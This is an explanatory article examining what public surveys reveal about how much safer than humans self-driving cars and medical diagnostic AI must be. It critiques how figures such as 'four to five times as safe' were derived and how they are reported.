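# What stated-preference surveys can and cannot tell us about safety thresholds for AI

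## What does it mean to ask how safe a machine must be?

Surveys of acceptable machine safety ask people how much safer or more accurate than a human a machine must be before they would use it or let others use it. The best-known examples concern self-driving cars. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans to imagine that Uber and Lyft had begun to offer fully autonomous cars, and to give the lowest level of safety they would accept for a ride. Respondents used a slider to set X for a car that "at minimum, drove X% more safely than the average human". At 0 the car crashed as often as the average driver, at 50 half as often, and at 100 never. The analysis covered 1,745 people. Almost none of the respondents could have ridden in such a car. The team ran a follow-up study in May 2018, and the robotaxi company Waymo had put its first minivans without backup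 drivers on the streets of Phoenix only the previous November, according to Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*.

Some researchers present numbers like these as specifications. Peng Liu of Tianjin University and two colleagues concluded from a Chinese survey that self-driving vehicles should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Liu said the results might help governments set "clear safety requirements" (Insurance Journal, 2018). Whether survey answers can help set such requirements depends on what question the respondents were answering.

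An answer on a slider is a stated preference, which is what people say they would accept, choose or pay. A revealed preference is one that a researcher infers from people's actual choices. KiM's *Traffic and transport risks* (2011), a summary from a Dutch government institute, gives the example of motorcyclists, who know they are more vulnerable than car drivers but ride anyway because the benefits outweigh the danger for them. From that choice, researchers can infer something about their acceptable risk, the level of risk that a person or a society is willing to live with in return for a benefit. Chauncey Starr argued from revealed preferences in 1969, and Baruch Fischhoff's group argued from stated preferences in 1978. Hardly anyone can buy a self-driving vehicle yet, so there are few choices to observe. For that reason, Liu, Wang and Vincent chose to use stated preferences in *Self-Driving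 Vehicles against Human Drivers*.

A deployment bar is the level of safety a system must reach before anyone may put it into use. Even when everybody agrees on what risk is acceptable, the bar can differ from that level because evidence about a new machine is limited. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Science News in 2017 that self-driving cars should perhaps be ten times safer than the average human driver before they are approved. He reasoned that a car that appears ten times safer on weak evidence is probably at least somewhat safer in fact. This argument about margins of error would hold even if the public were happy with a car exactly as safe as a human driver.

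### Riding, permitting, regulating

People often use one number to answer three questions: whether they would use the machine themselves, whether others may use it near them, and what rule a regulator should adopt.

Pollsters who ask these separately get different answers. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 US adults from May 2026, 36% had ridden in a driverless car or would definitely or probably want to. Slightly fewer, 31%, supported allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town, and 51% opposed it. On regulation, 71% wanted more. By then the technology was no longer imaginary for everyone, and 19% believed that driverless taxis already ran where they lived. The pattern is older than that, though. In Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars*, which draws on a survey from November 2021, 37% of US adults wanted to ride in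 one, 26% thought their widespread use a good idea for society, and 87% wanted driverless vehicles to face a higher testing standard than regular ones. Simple addition shows that at least 24% of adults both wanted a ride and wanted the stricter tests. (The answers are related all the same: of those who called the cars a bad idea for society, 89% would not ride.)

A rider in a self-driving car accepts some risk in exchange for a trip. A pedestrian at a crosswalk bears some of the same risk and gets nothing in return. A regulator has to consider everyone, including people whose alternative is a drunk driver. So there is no reason to expect all three to choose the same safety threshold.

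The gap between private and public answers can go in either direction. Transport economists usually value safety by observing how drivers choose between routes, but Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee (2017), in *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?*, questioned whether people make the same trade-off between time and safety when they think as citizens. Their follow-up with colleagues, *The consumer-citizen duality*, gives reasons why citizens prefer safety and drivers desire speed, which would make the public standard stricter. With automation, the private standard can be stricter. Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others*, found that Americans preferred lower levels of vehicle automation for themselves than for other people. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) reports a related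 split over cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save more people. Respondents called such cars the most moral, yet their median stated likelihood of buying one was 19, against 50 for a car that protected its occupants. Because the gap varies in direction, no standard correction can turn people's answers about what they would ride in into a public rule.

### Safer than which human?

The phrase "safer than a human driver" doesn't specify which human. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, pointed out that in practice it means the average driver, because the comparison has to use data about a whole population. This average is the mean, which a small number of bad drivers can shift substantially.

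Suppose that over ten years 90 of 100 drivers have one crash each and the other 10 have eleven each. That makes 200 crashes, so the mean is two per driver and the median is one. A machine with 1.5 crashes in the same period has 25% fewer than the mean but more than 90 of the 100 drivers.

Real crash records are lopsided in this way. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average* (2013) presents data sets in which between about 70% and 90% of drivers are safer than the mean driver. Part of that is luck, because most drivers, good or bad, have no accident in a period of one to three years. But the result still holds when the paper estimates each group's expected accidents over the long run. The US National Academies describe a similar pattern among 80 commercial drivers filmed during a week of normal work. Eleven of them accounted for 54% of all episodes of drowsiness and 29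 had none, a far wider spread than chance alone would produce.

A stricter baseline is a driver who is sober and paying attention. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) compared the company's software, in simulated tests, with a human who is always attentive, a standard it calls NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on"). The reason for wanting such a standard, according to the Changing Lanes newsletter essay *Better Than Whom?*, is that the average includes the worst drivers on the road. Vehicle-approval rules use a similar standard, a "competent and careful" driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested how competent and careful the official models of this driver are in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*.

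A machine five times as safe as the average driver would be about three times as safe as a sober, attentive one. According to Science News, alcohol was involved in 29% of fatal US crashes and distraction in 10%. If those crashes never overlapped, and a sober, attentive driver would have avoided all of them, 61 of every 100 fatal crashes would remain. The machine would cut the 100 to 20. Both assumptions favor the sober driver, so three times is the low end.

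Finally, many respondents compare the machine with themselves. Most drivers in Nees's online sample wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they thought they were before they would feel reasonably safe riding in it, buy it, or allow it on public roads. Shariff and colleagues asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as the respondent did, and the median answer was 66%. Someone who believes that would need a car almost three times as safe as the average driver just to match how safely they think they drive. Their belief may well be wrong, since most people tend to rate themselves above the average or the median (the better-than-average effect), but it is the baseline they use when they answer.

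How much safer a machine appears than a human driver also depends on the car the human drives. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, discuss Tesla's figures for its supervised self-driving mode: about 5.1 million miles per major collision, against some 0.7 million for a US benchmark. Tesla concludes that the system is about seven times safer than an average driver, but the benchmark includes many old cars without modern safety equipment. Compared with manually driven Teslas, Nebot and Berrio Perez put the advantage at 1.7 times. They treat both figures as indicative only, since nobody has adjusted them for who uses the feature and on which roads. Still, the system easily meets a requirement of "four to five times as safe" on the first baseline and falls far short of it on the second.

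### Percentages, ratios and percentiles

Surveys and companies express safety on several scales, and the conversions are easy to get wrong. The safety ratio is the human rate of harm divided by the machine's, so a ratio of 5 means the machine causes harm at one fifth of the human rate. If the machine removes a share *c* of the harm, the ratio is 1/(1 − *c*), so a 75% reduction gives a ratio of 4.

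The table applies this to an estimated 36,640 road deaths in the United States in 2025, a figure cited in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026). The last column shows how many people would die if every vehicle performed at the stated level and people drove as much as before.

| Cut in harm | Safety ratio | US road deaths a year |
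|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 36,640 |
| 10% | 1.1 | about 33,000 |
| 50% | 2 | about 18,300 |
| 75% | 4 | about 9,200 |
| 80% | 5 | about 7,300 |
| 90% | 10 | about 3,700 |
| 99% | 100 | about 370 |

Near the top of the percentage scale, small differences correspond to large differences in the ratio. Moving from 80% to 90% doubles the ratio, and so does moving from 90% to 95%. An answer of 100% has no corresponding ratio. Averages also depend on which scale is used. If one respondent asks for 50% and another for 90%, the mean is 70%, which corresponds to a ratio of 3.3, but the mean of their ratios is 6. Medians are mostly unaffected by the choice of scale, which is a good reason to prefer them when comparing surveys.

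Waymo's record shows that a safety threshold can shift by a factor of three if it doesn't specify whether it counts deaths, injuries or all collisions. The company describes its robotaxis as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", a claim that Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) sets beside a 94% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse, a human-to-Waymo ratio of nearly 17. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in four cities, a ratio of just over 5. When reductions are this large, even two percentage points change the ratio noticeably. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance, cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles with 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population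 and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which are ratios of 12.5 and 10.

"Safer than 80% of drivers" is a percentile rather than a ratio, so how many times safer than the mean the machine must be depends on how much drivers differ. In the imaginary population above, a machine must have fewer than one crash to beat 80 of the 100 drivers, which makes it a little over twice as safe as the mean. If the 100 drivers were nearly alike, with crash counts spread evenly between 1.8 and 2.2, the machine would beat 80 of them with about 1.88 crashes, which would make it only 1.06 times as safe as the mean.

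Shariff and colleagues ran into this difficulty. They suspected that many respondents in their first study had read "percent of accidents eliminated" as a percentile, so in the second they asked for percentiles, with the car having to be "a safer driver than X% of drivers in the US". But in the introduction to that question, they still explained safety as risk. They put the average driver's lifetime chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 600, and said this would become 1 in 660 in a car 10% safer and 1 in 1,200 in a car 50% safer. (1 in 1,200 is a 50% cut in risk, but a 10% cut would give 1 in 667; 1 in 660 comes from dividing the risk by 1.1.) A respondent who answered 80 may have wanted 80% fewer deaths or a car that drives more safely than 80% of drivers, and we can't tell which from the data.

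### Relative and absolute bars

All of these scales are relative because they compare the machine with the human record. An absolute bar is a rate of harm, such as deaths per person per year or per 100 million miles. Science News reported in 2017 that the rate for American drivers was about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

A safety threshold set relative to human drivers changes whenever people drive better or worse, and it differs between countries. Liu and colleagues cite yearly road deaths of 8.5 per 100,000 people in South Korea and 18.8 in China. Requiring driverless cars to be five times as safe as human drivers would therefore allow 1.7 deaths per 100,000 people in South Korea and almost 3.8 in China. The unit also matters, because if driverless cars halve deaths per mile but their convenience doubles the miles driven, yearly deaths stay the same.

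Liu and colleagues calculated the "four to five times" result from absolute judgements, without asking respondents for a multiple. They showed people risks such as one death a year for every 10,000 people and asked how acceptable each was. One group was told the risks came from human driving, the other that they came from a future with self-driving transport. Half of the Korean respondents accepted about 10 deaths per million people a year from human drivers and 2.2 from self-driving vehicles, a ratio of roughly 4.5. Actual Korean road deaths were 85 per million, 38 times what half the respondents would accept from self-driving vehicles.

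So the ratio compares two levels of risk that people called acceptable, and neither is the risk they actually face. Insurance Journal took four to five times as safe to mean a 75% to 80% cut in current traffic deaths. The arithmetic is right, but an 80% cut in Korea would leave 17 deaths per million, nearly eight times the level that half the respondents accepted for self-driving vehicles. A regulator could derive either threshold from the same questionnaire.

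In a choice experiment, respondents pick between options that differ in several features, rather than naming a threshold. The analyst then estimates from many such picks how much of one feature people would give up for another. In *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries*, for example, 8,002 respondents in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands chose between hypothetical routes with different costs, travel times and crash risks. These are still stated preferences, since nobody drives the routes. But respondents can accept a somewhat higher crash risk for a cheaper or quicker trip, which they could not express with a single slider.

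## How much safer than human drivers do people say self-driving cars must be?

The most quoted answer is that self-driving cars must be four to five times as safe as human drivers, a figure from surveys in China and South Korea. American and British researchers have instead used percentages, percentiles or plain words such as "much safer". In their surveys, only a minority of respondents would accept a car roughly as safe as a human driver. The answers from all these surveys can't be converted into a single multiple, and the four-to-five-times figure depends on several choices the analysts made after collecting the data.

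### How researchers calculated "four to five times"

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, devised the method for a survey of 499 people, who all lived in Tianjin, according to Tech Wire Asia's *How safe is ‘safe enough’ for self-driving cars?*. Liu, Wang and Vincent then put the same questions to 549 people in South Korea and analyzed both sets of answers together. In Korea, interviewers approached people in public places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations, and paid them to take part. The researchers acknowledge that the samples weren't representative, and about four in five of the Chinese respondents were under 40. None of the respondents had a realistic chance to try a self-driving car before answering, and a quarter of the Koreans had never heard of one.

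The researchers randomly gave each person one of two questionnaires. Both began with figures for road injuries and deaths. One group then answered questions about human driving. The other group saw a description and picture of self-driving vehicles and was told that they would handle daily transport in the future. Everyone rated 24 risks as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The risks covered eight frequencies each of property damage, injury and death, with the risks of death running from one person in 1,000 a year down to one in 10 million.

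For every risk, the researchers worked out what share of the group had picked one of the two accepting answers. They plotted this acceptance rate against the logarithm of the risk and fitted a line through the eight points, with separate lines for human driving and self-driving. For deaths in Korea, the lines were:

- human drivers: acceptance = −0.891 − 0.121 × ln(risk)
- self-driving vehicles: acceptance = −0.752 − 0.096 × ln(risk)

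Risk here is a person's yearly chance of dying, and an acceptance of 0.5 means that half the group accepts that risk. The lines fit the points closely. The last step is to choose an acceptance rate and solve the equations for the risk. At 0.5, this gives the Korean figures already mentioned, about 10 deaths per million people a year for human drivers and 2.2 for self-driving vehicles, a ratio of 4.6.

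The "four to five times" ratio is the distance between two curves, each drawn from the answers of a different group. Neither group saw the other's questionnaire, so no respondent actually said "four to five times".

The disagreement looks smaller if we compare the curves at a fixed level of risk. At one death a year per 100,000 people, the Korean lines put acceptance at 50% for human drivers and 35% for self-driving vehicles. Acceptance changes so slowly with risk that making self-driving vehicles ten times safer raises it by only 22 percentage points, so closing the 15-point gap takes a nearly fivefold improvement. With steeper curves, the same gap would have produced a much smaller multiple. Liu and his co-authors warn that people struggle with very small numbers, which could affect the shape of the curves.

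The ratio also depends on which acceptance rate the analyst picks, because the two lines aren't parallel. For deaths in Korea, the ratio is 3.0 at an acceptance rate of 30% and 8.7 at 80%. The researchers calculated it at six rates, from 30% to 80%, and averaged the results.

| Type of harm | South Korea: mean ratio (range) | China: mean ratio (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 5.5 (3.0 to 8.7) | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.4) |
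| Injury | 4.0 (2.8 to 5.3) | 2.4 (2.4 to 2.5) |
| Property damage | 3.5 (3.3 to 3.8) | 3.5 (2.7 to 4.4) |

"Four to five times" summarizes only the first row, and the Korean average is above that range. For injuries in China the ratio is 2.4, a reduction of 58%, compared with 75% to 80% for ratios of four to five. Liu and colleagues call the values "convergent", which overstates the agreement between averages that range from 2.4 to 5.5. The Chinese ratio for injuries is also lower than those for damage and death, although it should fall between them if people wanted a wider safety margin where more was at stake.

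Some of the figures in the averages describe risks that nobody rated. The smallest risk of death in the questionnaire was one in 10 million. To estimate what 80% of Chinese respondents would accept, the researchers had to extrapolate to about one in 21 million for human drivers and one in 133 million for self-driving vehicles, so the ratio of 6.4 comes entirely from extrapolation. The ratios at 50% acceptance, 4.6 in Korea and 4.3 in China, are within the range of the questions and are the best-supported numbers in the study. The Chinese survey also expressed the risks per kilometer driven, and the similar results further support these ratios.

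Even then, 50% is a choice. It marks the point at which half of each group finds the risk easy to accept, and someone who wanted 80% of Koreans to accept self-driving cars as readily as human drivers would take 8.7 from the same data. (The 2019 paper also proposed a far stricter standard, a hundredfold reduction in risk, but that comes from a comparison with actual road deaths.)

Others often leave out these details when they repeat the result. Tech Wire Asia reported that respondents "believe" self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, an engineering paper that proposes numerical safety targets, says respondents "expect" this. The researchers were more careful at first. In an interview about the Chinese survey, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe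 is Safe Enough?*, they described their results as coming "from a single survey, not conclusive" and hoped to repeat it in other countries. The Korean survey did so, but with the same lead researcher and nearly the same questionnaire, so any fault in the questions would affect both.

### A test with a taxi five times as safe

Liu, Wang and Vincent also tried to confirm the ratio directly. If people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, they should be about as willing to accept a self-driving car that is five times as safe as they are to accept a human driver.

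The researchers had already asked 273 Korean students to imagine taking a taxi that was as safe as the average human driver. Some were told that it had a human driver, and the rest that it drove itself. On a scale from 1 to 10, willingness to ride averaged 6.1 for the human-driven taxi and 4.6 for the self-driving one. For the new test, Study 4, the researchers asked 120 other young Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. Willingness to ride averaged 5.6. Acceptance of the trip's risks averaged 4.6, compared with 4.0 for the less safe self-driving taxi and 4.6 for the human-driven one. Neither of the new averages differed statistically significantly from that for the human-driven taxi, and the researchers took this as support for the four-to-five ratio.

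This support is weak because the team tested only one level of improvement, so nobody knows how a taxi two, three or ten times as safe would have done. Respondents may have read "five times" as just "much safer", in which case "three times" might have worked as well.

The failure to find a difference also doesn't show that people were equally willing to ride with either driver, especially with groups of 120 and 137 people. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the gap in willingness to ride that runs from about 0.3 points in favor of the self-driving taxi to about 1.3 points in favor of the human driver. The gap was 1.5 points at equal safety, so the data are consistent with fivefold safety closing it completely or barely narrowing it.

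The researchers also reused the earlier answers about the human-driven taxi, so respondents weren't randomly assigned to judge one vehicle or the other. The new respondents were 20.5 years old on average, about three years younger than the earlier sample, and fewer than a third had a driving license. The researchers note that young people may trust new technology more and take risks more readily. An older sample might have wanted the self-driving vehicle to be more than five times as safe, or might have refused it no matter how safe it was.

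### What Americans demanded of machines and of people

In the first of the American surveys by Shariff and colleagues, respondents named their threshold on a slider, so the researchers didn't have to estimate it by fitting a curve. The polling company YouGov recruited a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, education and politics. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. That share rose slowly at higher levels of safety.

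People were demanding of human drivers too, so the 11% does not reflect only their attitude to machines. Of the 1,745 people surveyed, 873 answered about self-driving cars, and 872 answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver whose safety the company had calculated from data collected by the car. At the 10% level, even fewer people would ride with the human driver than in the self-driving car. The self-driving car was at a disadvantage only at higher levels of safety. At 75% and 90% safer, which correspond to safety ratios of 4 and 10, significantly more people would accept the human driver.

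Asking people for a minimum level of safety may produce high answers whether the driver is a person or a computer. Taken literally, the answers about human drivers mean that about nine in ten Americans would refuse a ride with someone slightly safer than average, yet people regularly take taxis without knowing anything about the driver's record. It therefore makes more sense to compare the two groups' answers than to rely on the level either group demanded.

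The second survey, of 896 Americans, used percentiles, and respondents could now accept a driver who was worse than most. The result was similar. Except at the lowest thresholds, fewer people would ride in a self-driving car than with a human driver of the same rank. Nineteen people would ride in a self-driving car even if it ranked among the least safe drivers in the country, but only one would ride with a human driver of that rank. Shariff and colleagues suspect that the 19 were enthusiasts who wanted to try the technology whatever its safety record.

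In the team's larger follow-up of May 2018, 1,925 online workers wanted, on average, a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The typical driver is at the 50th percentile, so they wanted the car to be 29 percentile points above typical and a human driver to be 18 points above. By this measure, well over half of the extra safety they required of self-driving cars had nothing to do with automation. The true share may be larger, because the researchers had first warned half of the sample that people overrate their own driving, and this warning lowered the demands on human drivers.

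Nees's 2019 study compared self-driving cars with the respondent's own driving. Most drivers wanted a car safer than themselves, whether the question was about riding, buying or permitting. The answer about permitting is surprising, because the average driver is a more sensible comparison for other people's cars. The finding doesn't show how many times safer than the average driver a car must be, because "safer than me" could mean slightly or vastly safer than average, depending on how well people think they drive.

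### Has anything changed since 2021?

All of these surveys were conducted before most people could take a driverless taxi, and newer studies rarely repeat their questions. Rafe and Das observed in April 2026 that most research on acceptance measures people's general opinion of the technology and leaves out the comparison with human drivers. They still relied on Nees and on Liu's team for that comparison. No published survey seems to have repeated either the method used in China and Korea or the slider used in the United States in a city where robotaxis carry passengers.

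For *Driverless Futures?* (2022), Tennant, Stares and colleagues surveyed 4,860 people in the UK at the end of 2021 and asked them, as citizens rather than customers, how safe self-driving vehicles should be. About 61% picked one of the two strictest answers, which were that the vehicles should be far safer than even the best human driver or that they should never cause a serious crash. Another 18% said that matching an average driver was enough or that the level of safety made no difference. The rest chose something in between.

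Of the respondents who set a low bar for safety, 76% were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving vehicle, and 55% were totally uncomfortable. When asked what first came to mind, several had called the idea stupid or dangerous. Tennant and colleagues think these respondents didn't want the technology and so didn't engage with the question. Those with the most positive views of self-driving vehicles were more likely than others to demand a high level of safety.

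In the British data, a high threshold can come from someone who likes self-driving cars and expects them to deliver, and a low one from someone who will never use them. Tennant and colleagues found a similar disenchanted group among 1,890 Americans. A third sample, of 80 people with expertise in the field whom the researchers recruited through contacts and specialist forums, was much more enthusiastic than the public but set a considerably lower bar. These results complicate how we read every other survey of this kind, because a stated threshold is usually taken to measure reluctance, with someone who asks for 90% assumed to be harder to win over than someone who asks for 10%.

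*Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, by the behavioral scientist Suraci, reports a later British survey that asked more directly about use. The survey, of a representative sample of 1,000 people in December 2024, compared self-driving cars with a "competent and careful" driver, the standard British law had adopted that year.

| Safety of the automated vehicle, compared with a competent and careful driver | Share willing to use it |
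|---|---|
| slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| as safe | 36.8% |
| slightly safer | 56.5% |
| much safer | about 75% |

Acceptance rises most, by 33 points, between slightly less safe and equally safe. For roughly a third of the sample, a car that matched a careful driver was enough, and a majority accepted one slightly safer than that. These shares are much higher than the 11% of Americans who would ride in a car 10% safer than average, but the two results don't contradict each other. A careful driver is already safer than the average one, and "slightly safer" lets people imagine whatever improvement would satisfy them. Six years of news about self-driving cars may also have made people more accepting, but the figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

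In February 2025, Suraci's firm, DG Cities, asked people about small safety improvements expressed as numbers. Support for the widespread introduction of automated vehicles was almost twice as high if they would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% as it was if they would make no difference. Respondents were judging a benefit to the whole country rather than choosing a minimum for their own ride.

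Most people don't know how safe human drivers are, so any multiple they choose is hard to interpret. In the December survey, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official number was 29,711. Someone who believed the average guess and wanted automated vehicles to do no more harm than that would unknowingly be asking for them to be 2.6 times as safe as human drivers are.

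When people have time to discuss how safe self-driving cars should be, they may not think in multiples of human safety at all. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops that DG Cities helped to run with drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle. Participants talked about driving behavior, such as anticipating hazards, choosing a suitable speed and dealing safely with other people on the road. They didn't naturally bring up casualty statistics, and they generally knew little about real collision rates. They broadly accepted the "careful and competent" standard once they understood that it was stricter than average driving.

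People who would accept a car that matches a careful, competent driver may still be setting a standard as strict as any chosen on a slider. When participants discussed particular road incidents, they often assumed that such a driver would have avoided them. If people believe these drivers almost never crash, a car that is only as safe as a real careful driver will disappoint them.

### Places where robotaxis run

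American surveys from 2026 include people who have ridden in driverless cars, but they measure comfort and support rather than safety thresholds. In a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, reported in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. Among those who had already ridden in one, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who hadn't.

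The difference between cities is smaller but in the same direction. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a poll of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Parents were warier in both places, with about 30% willing to let a child ride in a robotaxi where Waymo operates and 12% where it doesn't.

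Riders' greater comfort doesn't show that experience lowers the safety people require. Nervous people mostly choose not to ride, so riders would be more comfortable even if the trip changed nobody's mind. Waymo also chose its cities, and their residents may have been more open to new technology from the start. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask the same people for a threshold before and after their first rides.

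The AAA Foundation (2026), a traffic-safety research group, found that American drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars between 2019 and 2025, even as robotaxi services grew. Over the same years they became more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains, so a dislike of automation in general doesn't explain the decline.

Some people may have no threshold. In another robotaxi poll, which the website techyes reported in 2026, 32% said they would prefer a human driver even if robotaxis were safe and cheaper. Someone with no threshold who is asked for a number can only pick the top of the scale or make one up, and either answer will raise the average.

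### Where the studies agree

In the Chinese, South Korean and American surveys that asked the same question about human drivers and self-driving cars, people required self-driving cars to be safer. The one clear exception was the small group of Americans who would accept a ride at the lowest levels of safety. The British surveys didn't ask what people would require of a human driver, so they can't show whether Britons also require more of self-driving cars.

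The studies agree more widely that acceptance rises gradually as safety improves. Liu's curves slope gently, willingness on the American sliders rises slowly, and in Britain each step up in safety brought in another group. None of the studies found a level at which the public as a whole switches from no to yes, so choosing a single threshold requires deciding how many people it should satisfy. In Suraci's sample, "slightly safer" than a careful driver would satisfy half of respondents, and "much safer" would satisfy three quarters. None of the survey's options would have persuaded the remaining quarter.

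## Do people ask the same of medical AI?

Doctors and patients want medical AI to make fewer mistakes than people do, much as they want self-driving cars to crash less often than human drivers. But a diagnostic system can miss a sick patient or raise a false alarm about a healthy one, and people set very different limits on these two mistakes.

The best evidence comes from *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* by Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026). In spring 2025 the team mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 Swedish physicians and 500 adults from the general population. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 other adults (31%) replied. Random samples are rare in this field, where researchers often rely on online panels, but the people who replied may still have had stronger views about AI than those who didn't.

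The questionnaire described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain need urgent care, doing the same for sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, respondents read how well humans perform, then gave the highest numbers of missed cases and unnecessary referrals they considered acceptable for an AI.

In the chest-pain case, a nurse refers 84 of 100 true emergencies. Physicians wanted the AI to catch 95, and the public wanted it to catch all 100. Of 100 patients who don't need a referral, the nurse refers 66 anyway, and both groups wanted the AI to refer no more than 50. Results for the other two tasks were similar.

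Physicians therefore asked for misses to fall from 16 to 5, a safety ratio of 3.2, but for unnecessary referrals to fall only from 66 to 50, a ratio of 1.3. The public also asked for 1.3 on unnecessary referrals, but wanted zero misses, which gives no finite ratio. The same scenario could thus yield 1.3, 3.2 or infinity as the medical counterpart of "four to five times as safe".

The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, a news release about the study, attributes the gap between the groups to different ways of weighing a missed case against unnecessary tests. That is plausible, but if physicians worried more about unnecessary tests, they should also have set a lower limit on unnecessary referrals, and both groups set the same limit. The answers are also suspiciously round, and someone who writes 0, 5 or 50 may just mean "none", "very few" or "half".

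### Missed cases and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of true cases a test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy. The nurse has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 34%. The public's ideal AI has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 50%.

Many diagnostic systems give each patient a score, and somebody chooses the cutoff above which the system raises an alarm. Lowering the cutoff catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy people. At the lowest possible cutoff, the system flags everyone, so it misses no sick patients. Arvidsson described this to the university as the easy way to avoid missed diagnoses: "just make it say that everyone is sick!"

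Suppose 1,000 people seek help for chest pain and 50 of them have an emergency. That share is close to the one in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018), which reports that about 5% of acute chest-pain patients in general practice have an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a similar sudden loss of blood flow to the heart). For these 1,000 people, the Swedish answers would give the following results.

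| Who decides | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|
| the nurse | 8 | 627 |
| an AI that physicians would accept | 2 or 3 | 475 |
| an AI that the public would accept | 0 | 475 |
| a rule that refers everyone | 0 | 950 |

If a survey asked only about missed cases, the rule that refers everyone would pass with a perfect score.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* tested a heart-attack detector on 5,031 patients, using one cutoff to rule heart attacks out and another to rule them in. The rule-out cutoff had a sensitivity of 97.6%, but it cleared only 706 patients (14%), 23 of whom were having a heart attack. The published figures imply a specificity of about 17%. The rule-in cutoff had a specificity of 88% but caught only about half of the heart attacks. Neither cutoff comes near 100% sensitivity with 50% specificity.

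Developers sometimes have good reason to favor specificity over sensitivity. *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram* describes an algorithm that detects abnormal thickening of the heart muscle with 100% specificity but only 58% sensitivity. The disease affects between 0.2% and 1.4% of people, so even a small rate of false alarms could overwhelm clinics. If 100,000 people were screened and 500 had the disease, this algorithm would find 290 of them and raise no false alarms. A test with 89% sensitivity and 88% specificity, the pooled average for similar algorithms, would find 445 but raise nearly 12,000 false alarms. Someone who insists on zero misses would reject both, even if the alternative were no screening.

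People can still reasonably want fewer misses and fewer false alarms at once. A system that is better at telling sick patients from healthy ones can deliver both, although moving the cutoff can't. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* pools studies of brain scans from patients who may have a blocked major artery. AI systems that also used clinical information missed 19 of every 100 blockages, compared with 38 for expert readers (81% versus 62% sensitivity). They raised false alarms for 8 of every 100 patients without a blockage, compared with 14 for expert readers (92% versus 86% specificity). The estimates are very uncertain, and the evidence is clearer for the gain in sensitivity than for the gain in specificity.

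Arvidsson and colleagues say that many existing systems fall short of their respondents' thresholds. For heart attacks on an ECG, *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* reports a pooled sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 96%. That sensitivity means about 11 of every 100 heart attacks are missed, more than twice what the Swedish physicians allowed for chest pain. However, the low false-alarm rate leaves room to lower the cutoff and catch more cases.

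No trial could show that a system meets the public's standard of perfection for chest pain. Even if an AI caught 300 emergencies out of 300, its true miss rate could be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview and focus-group research, also found that some people wanted AI to work "flawlessly". It found that everyone considered high accuracy essential but that people disagreed about the minimum.

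### What the Swedes already use

The Swedish respondents knew more about the technology than most people in the self-driving surveys did. By spring 2025, just over seven in ten physicians had tried chat-based AI tools, though few used them for clinical decisions. About one in ten members of the public had used AI for health advice. Trust was moderate, and few people reported high trust. Physicians trusted chat tools about as much as the AI systems that often interpret ECGs. This is surprising because, as the introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes, computerized ECG interpretation has been in use for decades, while generative AI has spread faster than it has been properly validated.

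*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson and Holmén, 2026) analyzed comments from a survey of 357 physicians in December 2023 and January 2024. Some said they already used tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion on possible diagnoses and rare cases, although these tools hadn't passed the assessment that European law requires for clinical use. The comments don't show how common such use was.

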